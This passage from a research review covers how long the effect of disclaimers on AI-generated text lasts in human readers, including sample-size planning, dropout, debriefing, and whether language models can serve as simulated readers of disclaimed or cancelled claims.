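The second comparison needs twice as many readers per group to detect a difference of the same size. The mean of a group of n readers has a variance of σ²/n. A comparison of two means has a variance of 2σ²/n, and a comparison of four has 4σ²/n, so n must double to give the same precision. An immediate experiment needed 400 people per group to detect a 5-point difference, so detecting a 5-point shrinkage takes 800. If 70% of people return, each delayed group must start with 800/0.7, or about 1,140. Three delayed groups of that size and three immediate groups of 800 require about 5,800 people in total.

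Measuring the rise also involves four means once the researcher subtracts any change in the no-claim arm, so detecting a 5-point rise also takes 800 people per group. The rise will usually be harder to detect than the shrinkage, because the fading of the claim's own effect makes the rise smaller. In the example, 50 people per group would be enough to detect the 20-point shrinkage but far too few to detect the 5-point rise. A study that finds a relative effect but no absolute one may have been too small to detect the absolute effect.

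The gap can shrink even if everyone remembers the disclaimer. Suppose the disclaimer always removed 62.5% of the claim's effect. As that effect faded from 40 points to 25, the gap would shrink from 25 points to about 16. Comparing the discount rate at each test distinguishes this from forgetting the disclaimer. The rate would stay at 62.5% in this case, but in the table it falls to 20%.

### Readers who don't come back

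Dropout distorts the results most when it differs between texts. Suppose 1,000 people read a text without the claim and another 1,000 read the claim with its note. Two weeks later, 800 of the first group return but only 700 of the second. Mean belief is 20 among those who return from the first group and 40 among those from the second, so the residual effect appears to be 20 points. But the note may have annoyed some suspicious readers, who then ignored the invitation to return. The second group would then have a smaller share of suspicious readers, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

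The researcher can't know what the missing people believed, but can calculate how much their absence might change the result. A common method, called Lee bounds, removes the surplus people from the group with the higher return rate. Here the researcher calculates the mean for the 800 people in the no-claim arm twice, once without the 100 highest ratings and once without the 100 lowest. If the 100 highest ratings average 70, the mean without them is 12.9. If the 100 lowest are all zero, the mean without them is 22.9. The residual effect is therefore between about 17 and 27 points.

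These bounds apply to people who would have returned whichever text they read. They also assume that the disclaimed text may have discouraged some people from returning but made no one more likely to return. Even then, a ten-point difference in return rates has produced a ten-point range, so it is worth paying people well for the second session.

Dropout also affects the comparison between test times, even when it is equal in every arm. The immediate groups include everyone, but the delayed groups include only people who came back. If those people tend to be careful readers, they may have discounted the story more from the start, which would hide a rise over time. One solution is to invite the immediate groups back too and compare only people who returned. The immediate groups would then also need about 1,140 people each, for a total of about 6,800.

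Return rates vary between studies. In the first two experiments by Ecker and colleagues, about 89% and 85% of participants returned after two days. In the fake-news study *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, 79% returned after two weeks, and return rates did not differ detectably between groups given different types of warning. Equal return rates are reassuring but don't prove that the same kinds of people returned in each group, so researchers should also compare the returning participants in each group on characteristics recorded beforehand.

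### Corrections after two days

The first experiment by Ecker and colleagues has most of the groups that a delayed test needs. People read four fictional news reports, including one about a wildfire. One report had no false claim, one had an uncorrected false claim, and two had false claims corrected in different styles. The version of each report varied from person to person. The researchers analyzed answers from 357 people tested after a minute and 413 tested after two days.

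After two days, people relied more on the corrected claims, but they also gave higher ratings to the false cause when their report had never mentioned it. If the comparisons were about equally noisy, the published test statistics imply that the residual effect hardly changed. Without the no-claim version, the researchers could easily have mistaken this general rise for an absolute sleeper effect, in which the false impression grows over time.

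Ecker and colleagues found that the gap between corrected and uncorrected claims shrank over two days, in a test they had not registered in advance. They attribute this to ordinary forgetting, and people's scores on questions about details of the reports did fall from 81% to 62%. The smaller gap may be less worrying than it seems, because by the same rough calculation the gap and the claim's own effect both shrank by about a third. The discount rate was about 82% at first and 77% two days later, so the corrections still removed most of the claim's remaining effect.

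In their second experiment, the researchers corrected common myths, such as the belief that stress causes stomach ulcers. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the myths was about half a point higher two days after the correction than immediately after it. The increase is small, but two days is short compared with the delays in most research on the sleeper effect.

### Fake-news warnings after one and two weeks

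Tests with longer delays have given less encouraging results. In two experiments reported in *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021), 2,683 people rated 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it with the headline, and some saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines without tags.

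| When the tag appeared | Headlines misjudged a week later, compared with no tags |
|---|---|
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |

These figures combine true and false headlines, and much of the advantage of late tags came from the true ones. For false headlines alone, tags shown with the headline and tags shown after it both reduced belief a week later, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. Tags shown before the headline had no detectable effect.

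Brashier and colleagues suggest that a late tag is easier to remember because it works as feedback on a judgment the reader has just made. The Halden note also comes last, but an ordinary reader hasn't rated the story before reaching it, so the benefit may be smaller. The result complicates the idea of moving the note to the top to prevent a later rise, because a late note that loses some of its effect can still leave people less misinformed than an early one they never took in.

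*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* covers a longer delay. Participants rated the accuracy of 15 headlines, three of them made up by the researchers, on a five-point scale. Depending on the group, a warning that a headline was "entirely made up and false" appeared before the headline, below it, or on the next page, after participants had rated it. The last group's first ratings show what people believed without a warning.

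People who had already seen the warning rated false headlines that suited their politics 1.28 points lower than people who had not yet seen one. For false headlines that didn't suit their politics, the difference was 0.73 points. Two weeks later, the difference between the two groups was only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. Across all the groups, people judged an average of 1.36 of the three false headlines to be true, although the researchers had told everyone that these headlines were invented. A fifth of the participants said they remembered at least one of the invented stories from outside the study.

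This is good evidence that a warning's advantage can disappear, but it doesn't show that the warnings had stopped working altogether. By the second session everyone had seen a warning, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. The false headlines also appeared without warnings in the second session. People who remembered that false headlines had come with warnings, but not which headlines they were, may have taken the missing warning as a sign that a headline was true.

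The two studies also found opposite effects of placement. After two weeks, people who had seen the warning before the headline believed the false headlines slightly less than those who had seen it below the headline. Brashier and colleagues found the reverse after one week. Neither study shows conclusively where to put a disclaimer to limit belief weeks later.

### Deepfakes of politicians

Michael Hameleers and three colleagues followed viewers of political deepfakes for several days, in experiments they report in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in 2021, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), a report for a psychology news site. Participants answered questions at the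 start, two days later, and three days after that.

The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seem to sympathize with the people who had stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, seem to attack immigrants. Viewers found both much less believable than genuine speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Some viewers read a point-by-point fact-check right after the video, which further lowered their belief in the video but did not restore their opinion of the politician.

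By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded, whereas a sleeper effect would have made it grow. Petrova gives no effect sizes, so readers can't compare how fast the effects of the video and the fact-check faded. The same people also answered questions three times, which may have kept reminding them that the video was suspicious.

A mistaken warning can also have a lasting effect. In an experiment by Hameleers and Franziska Marquart, people watched a genuine video message that someone had accused of being misinformation or disinformation. The accusation made the video seem less credible, and this effect lasted for the three days of the study, whose second session had 788 participants. Researchers who test how long the effects of disclaimers last should therefore include some true items with mistaken disclaimers, to see whether the harm to true claims lasts as long as the protection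 against false ones.

### How fast does AI persuasion fade?

Whether belief in a disclaimed claim rises depends partly on how long the claim's own effect lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far. People in the UK discussed policy questions by text with either an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Researchers recontacted the participants in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again.

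| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (–1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI's effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size but was still detectable. In a further study, the AI persuaded people to give more to charity, but about four and a half months later its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered the follow-up in advance. But people returned at similar rates after talking to an AI or a human, and the AI's advantage in changing attitudes remained when the researchers calculated bounds to account for dropout.

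These conversations carried no disclaimer, so they show only how fast a message's own effect fades. If the Halden claim's effect faded as much, it would fall from 40 points to about 6, and belief would be at most 26 even if every reader had forgotten the note. Any rise above the initial 35 would have to happen before then.

The follow-up can't show what happened in the first weeks. If the AI's effect had faded at a steady rate over the ten months, it would have lost only about 8% in the first two weeks. The Halden claim would then still add almost 37 points, and if the note's effect had fallen to 5 points, belief would have risen from 35 to about 52. But people usually forget fastest at the beginning, so the early loss was probably larger. Attitudes to policies may also fade faster or slower than belief in a factual claim about an unfamiliar brand.

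None of these delayed experiments used chatbot text with a disclaimer. The studies of headlines, fictional reports and videos suggest that a disclaimer on such text would lose some of its effect within a week or two, but they don't show how much. The six-group Halden experiment would measure the loss directly.

### Correcting the false claims afterwards

A delayed test leaves some participants misinformed between the two sessions. Researchers normally end a study with a debriefing, in which they explain its purpose and correct anything false. They can't debrief participants after the first session of a delayed test, because the debriefing is itself a retraction and would replace the disclaimer they want to study.

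Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, tested whether the effect of a thorough debriefing lasts. In May 2020, readers of an Irish news site saw four true stories about COVID-19 and two the researchers had made up, one of which claimed that coffee drinkers had milder symptoms. At the end of the session, the researchers showed each false story again, said they had invented it, and gave correct information on its subject. A week later, 1,547 people completed a follow-up with the same false stories and two new ones.

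Average belief in the false stories fell from 28.9 to 20.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. The share of cases in which people claimed to remember the invented events fell from 12% to 7.25%. The study also found no delayed rise in people's intentions to act on the stories, such as by drinking more coffee.

Greene and Murphy debriefed everyone because they were unwilling to leave people with false beliefs about the virus during the pandemic. The new stories partly make up for the lack of a comparison group that wasn't debriefed. In the follow-up, people gave an average rating of 18.9 to the false stories they had seen before and 22.1 to the new ones. Most of the fall from 28.9 therefore seems to be general wariness, which is unsurprising because people had just learned that the same researchers had deceived them. The 3-point difference between old and new stories is better evidence that the specific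 corrections lasted, and it probably understates their effect, since repetition would normally make the old stories seem truer.

A few beliefs persisted even after a second debriefing. Immediately afterward, about a fifth of participants still said they believed a false story linking the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica.

Greene and Murphy advise naming and correcting each false claim, since a general explanation of the study is usually not enough. The debriefing for the Halden experiment should say that the brand doesn't exist and that the researchers invented the report of lead. Waiting two weeks to say so does little harm, because nobody can buy or avoid a Halden filter. The same delay in correcting a false claim about a real medicine could affect someone's health, so an invented medicine would be safer.

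People who drop out need the correction too, and at a 70% return rate there would be about 340 of them in each delayed group. After the second session closes, the researcher should send the correction to everyone who took part. Its first line should state the false claim and say that it was invented, since some people will read no further.

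## How is a language model set up as a stand-in reader?

The delayed Halden experiment needs about 5,800 people for a single text, and it leaves many of them misinformed for two weeks. A stand-in reader is a language model that takes the place of these participants. It can answer the same questions thousands of times at little cost, but the meaning of its answers depends on what the researcher asks it to do.

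### Judge, participant or the model's own answer

| Role | Halden prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | "A hundred adults who have never heard of Halden read the page below once. They then rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that Halden filters leach lead. What is their average rating?" | The model's forecast of what people would conclude |
| Simulated participant | "You work in a shop and skim the news on your phone. Read the page below." Then: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that Halden filters leach lead?" | The answer of one imagined reader, which the researcher averages with many others |
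| The model's own probability | The page, then: "Do Halden filters leach lead? Answer yes or no." | How far the page shifts the probability that the model gives to "yes" |

In all three roles, the researcher still has to run the no-claim, claim-alone and disclaimed versions of the page.

Abdulhai and colleagues use a language model as a judge for the belief misalignment measure described earlier. The score is the increase in misalignment over a whole dialogue, divided by the number of the speaker's remarks. In 60 dialogues, it correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive the speaker was. However, the listener in their formal model treats whatever the speaker asserts as very probably true. To cover disclaimers, the listener would have to treat remarks the speaker has disowned as less likely to be true.

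A judge may also assess whether the claim is true instead of whether readers would believe it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports a similar error. When users stated a false belief, models often checked the claim and overrode what the users had said they believed. Adding a single instruction made this less common. The Halden prompt could likewise end, "Do not assess the claim. Estimate only what these readers would say."

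*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that compares the probabilities a model gives to answers with and without a text. For a yes-or-no question, its simplest form is the probability of "yes" with the text minus the probability without it. If the no-claim page is used as the comparison instead of no text, the score measures a residual effect on the model rather than on people. Probabilities are more sensitive than answers. In a test with 500 questions about official languages, some false sentences made the wrong answer much more probable without making it the model's top choice. An earlier score, in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), measures the size of a change but not its direction. It would be about the same for a page that raised the probability from 20% to 35% as for one that lowered it to 7.5%.

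A model's starting point may also differ from a person's. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models accepted at most 1% of claims about invented people before they saw a report. When the models could answer "unsure," copies of a report moved them from "unsure" to "true." A model's "no" about Halden before it reads anything may therefore reflect only a lack of evidence, so the question should include a "don't know" option.

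### Readers who know and remember too much

The simulated participant comes closest to a reader experiment, but its answers show more knowledge and contain fewer mistakes than those of the people it represents, a problem called hyper-accuracy. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) reports that most of its simulated participants gave the melting point of aluminum as exactly 660 degrees Celsius. In *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), most simulated interviewees in a relaxed chat about exercise recited World Health Organization guidelines word for word.

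No model has useful knowledge about an invented brand, so the main concern for the Halden item is memory. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people and nine models on ten memory tasks. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to imitate a human participant made no difference on this task and helped only inconsistently on the others.

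In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) asked six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader and told them that the student might get some answers wrong. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 answered 69% of the questions correctly, while the models answered 96% to 98.5% correctly. The more capable models were even less like the pupils.

More detailed descriptions of people may not solve this. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), basing simulated participants on real people's surveys and interviews reduced most distortions by about half but did not measurably reduce "hyper-rationality." Hyper-rationality also persisted in economic games after the researchers trained the model further.

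People in the Halden experiment answer questions after the page is gone, so they may remember what the story said about lead but forget the note saying "this story is invented". A model normally answers with the whole page, including the note, still in its context window, the text it can draw on while producing a reply. If people's remaining belief comes from forgetting the note, the simulation will miss it and overstate how well the disclaimer works. A model may still misread a note or give it too little weight, but its mistakes won't necessarily resemble people's.

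### The KnowledgeGain simulator, step by step

In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) built a simulated participant that has to answer from memory. They wanted to estimate how much people learn from science news without testing people on every article.

The study began with 30 undergraduates in science and technology subjects and 30 research topics. For each topic, the students answered six questions, read a text about it, and answered the same questions again without looking back at the text. Each student read news articles on ten topics, abstracts of scientific papers on ten, and social media posts on ten. Average scores were about 21% before reading and rose to 80% after news articles, 75% after abstracts and 49% after posts.

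**Reader profiles.** Soós and colleagues sorted the students into five profiles by how they had answered. There were eight "heavy abstainers," eight "cautious gist readers," seven "average gist readers," four "overconfident misreaders" and three "confident guessers." Each profile is a paragraph of instructions for the model, and the simulator uses the profiles in the same proportions as among the students. The heavy abstainer profile, for instance, tells the model to skim the text and choose "I do not know" unless the answer is immediately obvious.

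In the memory-trace setup, the model reads an article, then writes two short versions of what the reader it stands in for might remember and gives each a probability. The program picks one at random using those probabilities. It then asks the question again, showing the model the chosen memory instead of the article.

The researchers score the "I do not know" option as a wrong answer but also record it separately, so they can tell whether a reader who later answers correctly has filled a gap in knowledge or corrected a mistake. Before reading, the simulator automatically chooses this option whenever the model classifies the subject as technical or unknown.

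The model writes a probability for each option, such as 50% for one answer, 20% for another and 30% for "I do not know," and the program uses those probabilities to draw one at random. If the model chose the answer itself, it might pick the most likely option nearly every time, and the simulated readers would agree with one another far more than people do.

**Calibration.** Finally, the researchers adjust the simulator's settings until its shares of correct, wrong and "I do not know" answers are as close as possible to the students'. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

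D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the share of people who gave outcome x, Q(x) is the simulator's share, and the sum runs over the three outcomes. The divergence is zero when the shares are identical, and it becomes large when the simulator almost never gives an outcome that people often give. In one comparison, students' answers were 35.2% correct, 40.7% wrong and 24.1% "I do not know," while the simulator's were 38.2%, 31.0% and 30.8%. The three terms are –0.029, 0.111 and –0.059, so the divergence is 0.023.

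### How closely did it match the students?

The table shows the fit at each stage. The errors are in percentage points.

| What readers had seen | KL divergence | Error in share correct | Error in share "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.090 | 15.1 | 19.3 |
| News article | 0.021 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| Abstract | 0.007 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Social media post | 0.119 | 6.8 | 22.4 |

The simulator matched students best after they had read an abstract or a news article. Before the students read anything, its answers still showed more knowledge than theirs, and after short posts it output "I do not know" too often.

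Soós and colleagues also ran an ablation to test what each part of the system contributed. They started with a model that only answered the questions and added one part at a time.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | – |
| Direct answers | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | 4.953 |
| With reader profiles | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 4.897 |
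| With memory trace | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 4.613 |
| With "I do not know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.381 |
| With stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.023 |

With plain prompting, the stand-in readers were nearly always right and never abstained. Adding profiles barely changed this. Adding the memory trace lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the last two additions had larger effects.

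The steep fall in KL divergence when the "I do not know" option arrives is partly an artifact. The formula divides by the simulator's share, so a share of zero makes the divergence infinite. The published values fit a calculation that replaces zero with about one in a billion, and a different replacement would have given quite different values. The earlier versions also seem to have had no such option to choose. The percentages are a better guide to what each part did. (The students' 35.2% is itself puzzling, because their scores averaged about 21% before reading and 68% after it. The ablation may cover only some of their answers.)

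Matching overall shares is also much easier than matching people's answers to particular questions. The final version's KL divergence, measured question by question, was still 1.93, and the correlation between simulated and human knowledge gain was only 0.26, no better than before the researchers added stated probabilities. Balog and Bakken showed that a matching average is weak evidence. They randomly changed a model's correct answers to wrong ones until its mean score equaled the pupils', and the result gave almost no information about which questions the pupils found hard. A study of the Halden item needs a good estimate for one particular claim, so the poor match on individual questions matters more than the close match in overall shares.

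Soós and colleagues do not report testing the fit on data held out from the calibration. The same 30 students supplied the profiles, the target shares for the calibration and the data for the comparison, so some of the agreement comes from the fitting itself.

A second study with new readers and new articles provides a partial check. Participants read articles by two AI news writers on 20 topics. Normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that readers achieved, averaged 0.719 for one writer and 0.777 for the other. The simulator's figures were 0.330 and 0.378, so it ranked the writers correctly but put the gains at about half their actual size. With only two writers, guessing would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. The simulator also had an advantage because the researchers had used it to select the articles on which they trained the better writer. Across individual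 topics, simulated and human gains were only weakly related. Soós and colleagues recommend using the simulator to screen articles, not to replace human tests.

Balog and Bakken's approach is safer. They split 80 school classes in half, compared the models with one half, and used the other to show how much real pupils vary. They also replaced the text with a short list of facts, but based the list's length on research on human memory instead of tuning it to the pupils' answers. With four facts, the models' average scores came within 3 to 13 percentage points of the pupils', compared with 27 to 30 points for plain prompting. The two halves of the pupils differed by 2.6 points.

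### Adapting the simulator to disclaimed claims

The KnowledgeGain simulator measures how well readers learn true facts, so using it on disclaimed claims would be an extension that the study did not test. Forgetting part of a science article usually lowers a reader's score, but forgetting part of the Halden item could move belief in either direction, depending on whether the reader forgets the lead or the note.

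Some changes are straightforward. The simulator would have to state a probability that the filters leach lead. Otherwise, before reading, it would probably classify Halden as unknown and answer "I do not know" every time, which gives no baseline belief to subtract. The researcher would also have to recalibrate the simulator with human answers from the no-claim, claim-alone and disclaimed arms.

The profiles are a bigger problem, because some of them contain the result the researcher wants to measure. The instructions for average gist readers list missing a "not" as a common slip. Cautious gist readers easily misremember hedging words, and overconfident misreaders tend to ignore them. Suppose a page denies that Halden filters leach lead, and seven of the 30 readers are average gist readers. If all seven miss the "not" and believe the claim at 60%, while everyone else stays at 20%, mean belief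 would be about 29%. The residual effect of 9 points would come entirely from the instructions, so it would be no evidence about real readers.

Balog and Bakken found that keeping a random selection of facts in the memory trace worked about as well as letting the model choose the most important ones, so on their reading test the amount of information mattered more than the selection. For the Halden item, however, the selection could decide the result. The item has five sentences, so a reader who keeps four at random loses the note "this story is invented" one time in five. A model that chooses the most important sentences would probably keep the note nearly every time, because it changes the meaning of all the others. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their simulator stores accurate paraphrases, while a child may miss the main point or remember it wrongly.

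A model that sees the whole page at once can also take the note into account from the first sentence, whereas a person reaches it only after picturing the contaminated water. *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by showing models literary excerpts one segment at a time and asking for an emotional rating after each. It compared the ratings with those of 81 people who had read the excerpts in the same way. The models followed the ups and downs of people's ratings better than simple rules based on position or emotional words did, but not their numerical level. For Halden, the model could write its memory trace after the four sentences about lead, then see the note and revise the trace. It might then keep conclusions drawn before the note, as people seem to do.

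### Can a short memory trace imitate two weeks?

If a trace can lose information, a researcher might simulate a delayed test by making it lose more. This could work only if the trace loses the claim and the disclaimer at the rates human readers forget them.

Suppose that a share c of readers still remember the claim, and that a share d of those readers also remember the note. Using the earlier Halden numbers, and assuming that people either remember each part fully or not at all:

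belief = 20 + 40c − 25cd

Right after reading, c and d are both 100% and belief with the note is 35. To reach the earlier example's two-week figures of 45 without the note and 40 with it, c has to fall to 62.5% and d to 32%. If the simulator reduced both to 62.5%, belief with the note would be 35.2, almost no change, and the researcher would miss the sleeper effect. If it always dropped the note and kept c at 62.5%, belief would rise to 45, but only because the researcher had built in the rise.

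*Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) reviews more elaborate memory systems, including one that weights stored interactions by how recent and relevant they are. Recency would hardly separate the claim from the note after two weeks, because people read both within the same minute. Relevance might, since a memory search for "Halden" and "lead" would match the report but not the words "this story is invented." Retrieving the report without the note would resemble the dissociation that Hovland and Weiss proposed. But this would depend on the note's wording, since the search might also retrieve a note that named Halden.

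The human data behind the simulators described here come from tests without a long delay. Wang and colleagues' participants completed all their tasks in a single session of up to an hour, and the students in the KnowledgeGain study answered after reading. Wang and colleagues found that models with a four-item memory came closer to people's scores but made different errors. After getting one digit of a sequence wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for these models.

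General data on forgetting are probably not enough to fix this. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 five people's results on a memory task, its performance on that task became more like people's. Results from a different memory task made little difference. Similarly, data on how people forget digits or science news may not show how they forget disclaimers.

To set c and d, researchers would need to have people read claims with notes, then answer memory questions immediately and after delays such as two days, one week, two weeks and four weeks, with different people answering at each delay. If 400 people return after two weeks and 250 of them remember the claim, the 32% estimate for the note has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That changes predicted belief by less than one point, so a single text doesn't require a very large sample.

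It is harder to choose whether the simulation should use recall or recognition of the note. Suppose that after two weeks only 6% of those who remember the claim can recall the note unprompted, but 60% can pick it out of a list. With c at 62.5%, a simulation based on recall would give a belief of about 44, a large rise, while one based on recognition would give about 36, almost no rise. The researcher can find out which works better only by measuring people's actual beliefs after two weeks, and would have to check the choice on texts that weren't used to make it. A simulated delay could therefore help extend delayed experiments to new texts, but it can't replace the initial experiments.

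## Do language models fail to discount retractions and negations as people do?

A memory trace can make a model lose the Halden note about as often as people forget it. But this won't help if the model responds to the note differently than people do when the note is still available to it. Most researchers who test language models have asked whether models interpret negations and corrections correctly, not whether a withdrawn claim influences models as it does people.

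### What would count as a match?

A stand-in reader matches people if each disclaimed text leaves about the same residual effect in both, and if the same changes to a text increase or reduce that effect in both. The second condition matters because a single number can match by chance. For example, a model that added 15 points of belief to every disclaimed claim would match people on the Halden item but not on most others.

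Human experiments suggest three changes to try with language models: adding another explanation for the event, making the retraction's source less trustworthy, and waiting before asking questions. Changing the source's credibility is probably the weakest test of the three, because a perfectly logical reader would respond to it too. A delay is a stronger test because it changes people's answers without giving them new evidence.

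A language model used as a stand-in reader also has to show no extra belief after a correction when people show none. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, researchers told participants that the AI arguing for a conspiracy theory had misled them, and a second AI rebutted each of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. A model that always showed some leftover belief would mispredict this result.

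### Two opposite errors

If a language model standing in for readers fully discounted disclaimed statements, it would put belief at 20 after the disclaimed Halden item, while people average 35. An evaluator who relied on the model would then approve a text that leaves people with a false impression.

Suppose the same model misses the word "not" 40% of the time. In the earlier example, people who read only "Halden filters did not leach lead" average 12, compared with a baseline of 20. If the model responds as it would to the plain claim when it misses the "not," and as people do otherwise, its average is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 12, or about 31. The evaluator would then report that the sentence does harm, although it actually reassures people.

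| Text | Residual effect in people | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Halden item with its note | 15 | 0 |
| Denial alone | –8 | 11 |
| Average of the two | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The model ranks the two texts in the wrong order, but its average is only 2 points off. The model could therefore look accurate in a study that reported a single average for a mixed set of disclaimers.

### Withdrawn suggestions in ImplicatureX

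Probably the closest comparison of people and models so far uses ImplicatureX, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' collection of 271 suggestions and canceling remarks. Of these, 46 depend on the word "some," 31 come from *Wall Street Journal* articles, 144 are two-line exchanges from earlier test sets, and 50 come from recordings of real telephone conversations. In one of the telephone conversations, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speakers golf near home, and "Unfortunately the house is taking up time" cancels the suggestion.

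The researchers asked each model whether the suggested belief was true or false, once without the canceling remark and once with it. Write p for the probability of "true" without the remark and q for the probability with it. They calculated three accuracies:

- **Implicature recognition** is the share of items with p above 50%.
- **Cancellation recognition** is the share with q below p.
- **Belief update** is the share that meet both conditions.

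A model that went from 70% to 40% on the golf item would pass all three. One that went from 30% to 10% would pass only the second, because it had never picked up the suggestion.

For people, the researchers used likelihood ratings from 90 volunteers. They counted people as recognizing a suggestion if the average rating, adjusted for how each person used the scale, was above zero. They counted people as recognizing its cancellation if the average was lower with the canceling remark than without it.

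The largest and newest models came close to people on some kinds of items, but not on natural conversation. The table gives results for the 50 natural-conversation items. "Thinking" marks versions that reason at length before answering, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| | Recognized the suggestion | Lowered belief after the canceling remark | Did both | Share of recognized suggestions then lowered |
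|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 92% | 72% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 42% | 84% | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 46% | 46% | 40% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 44% | 36% | 34% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 72% | 54% | 77% |

The best of the largest models updated correctly on 40% of these items, compared with 72% for people. Size didn't help much here, since Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, reached 54%.

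The last column shows that Qwen 3 32B Thinking scored low almost entirely because it missed what speakers implied, rather than because it kept beliefs after they were cancelled. It recognized only 21 of the 50 suggestions but lowered its belief in 20 of those 21. People recognized 39 and lowered their belief in 36. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, recognized 30 suggestions but lowered its belief in only 18.

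OpenAI's models may also handle cancellation better than their scores indicate. The researchers read probabilities directly from open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained model), so even a fall from 3% to 2% counted. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they asked each question ten times and counted the answers, so if all ten were "false" before the canceling remark, the measured belief could not fall. The results look consistent with this. GPT-5.4 Thinking lowered its belief in only one of the 28 suggestions it failed to recognize, while Qwen 3 32B Thinking did so for 22 of 29.

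### Does an explicit negation help?

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also wrote blunter canceling remarks, such as "I'm not saying that you could help" in the conversations. With these remarks, recognition of cancellations on the natural items rose from 82% to 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 84% to 88% for Qwen 3 32B Thinking and from 38% to 50% for GPT-5.4. They suggest that difficulty with negation may explain some of the remaining errors.

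However, the counting problem probably explains some of GPT-5.4's. The volunteers rated only the original remarks, so none of these figures can be compared with a human score. And a speaker who is "not saying" something hasn't called it false, so a large drop in belief may not be warranted.

A third set of follow-up remarks was unrelated to the suggestion. GPT-5.4 Thinking kept its answer on 96% of natural items after these remarks, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them. The scores for maintaining and changing beliefs are hard to compare, though, because a model that ignores everything also keeps its answer. The smallest Qwen 3 model favored "false" on every item, so it scored 0% on recognizing suggestions and 100% on maintaining its beliefs.

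The models also answered some items correctly without reading the remark. When the researchers removed the remark and its context and asked only about the belief, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the expected answer on all 46 "some" items. Halden should be less prone to this problem because models have no prior knowledge of the brand, although they may have expectations about water filters in general.

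### Why lower accuracy is not human-like error

The measures count any fall in belief as recognizing a cancellation. A fall from 60 to 59 after the Halden note would count the same as a fall from 60 to 20. A group of readers could therefore score 100% on all three measures and still have a large residual effect on every item. People's high scores here are compatible with a good deal of leftover belief, so a model's lower score does not show that it under-discounts as people do.

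To stand in for readers, a model must also make its errors on the same texts as they do. Suppose that after retractions, people still believe three claims out of ten, and a model also treats three as true. If the two sets of three don't overlap, the model is as accurate as people are, but its answers differ from theirs on six of the ten texts.

On the natural items, suggestions that volunteers rated as likelier before the canceling remark also tended to seem likelier after it (a correlation of 0.63). Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues take this to mean that strong suggestions are harder to cancel, but it could also arise if every canceling remark lowered belief by about the same amount. In either case, a researcher could compare the ratings after cancellation with a model's probabilities, item by item, to see whether the suggestions that people still find likelier are also the ones to which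 the model gives higher probabilities.

The human scores may also make people look somewhat better at the task than they are. Volunteers first practiced on six examples and had to try again if they rated a canceled suggestion as likely, so they had learned what the researchers expected. Each score is also based on the average of about five people's ratings, which varies less than one person's rating.

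### Negation tests from 2023 to 2026

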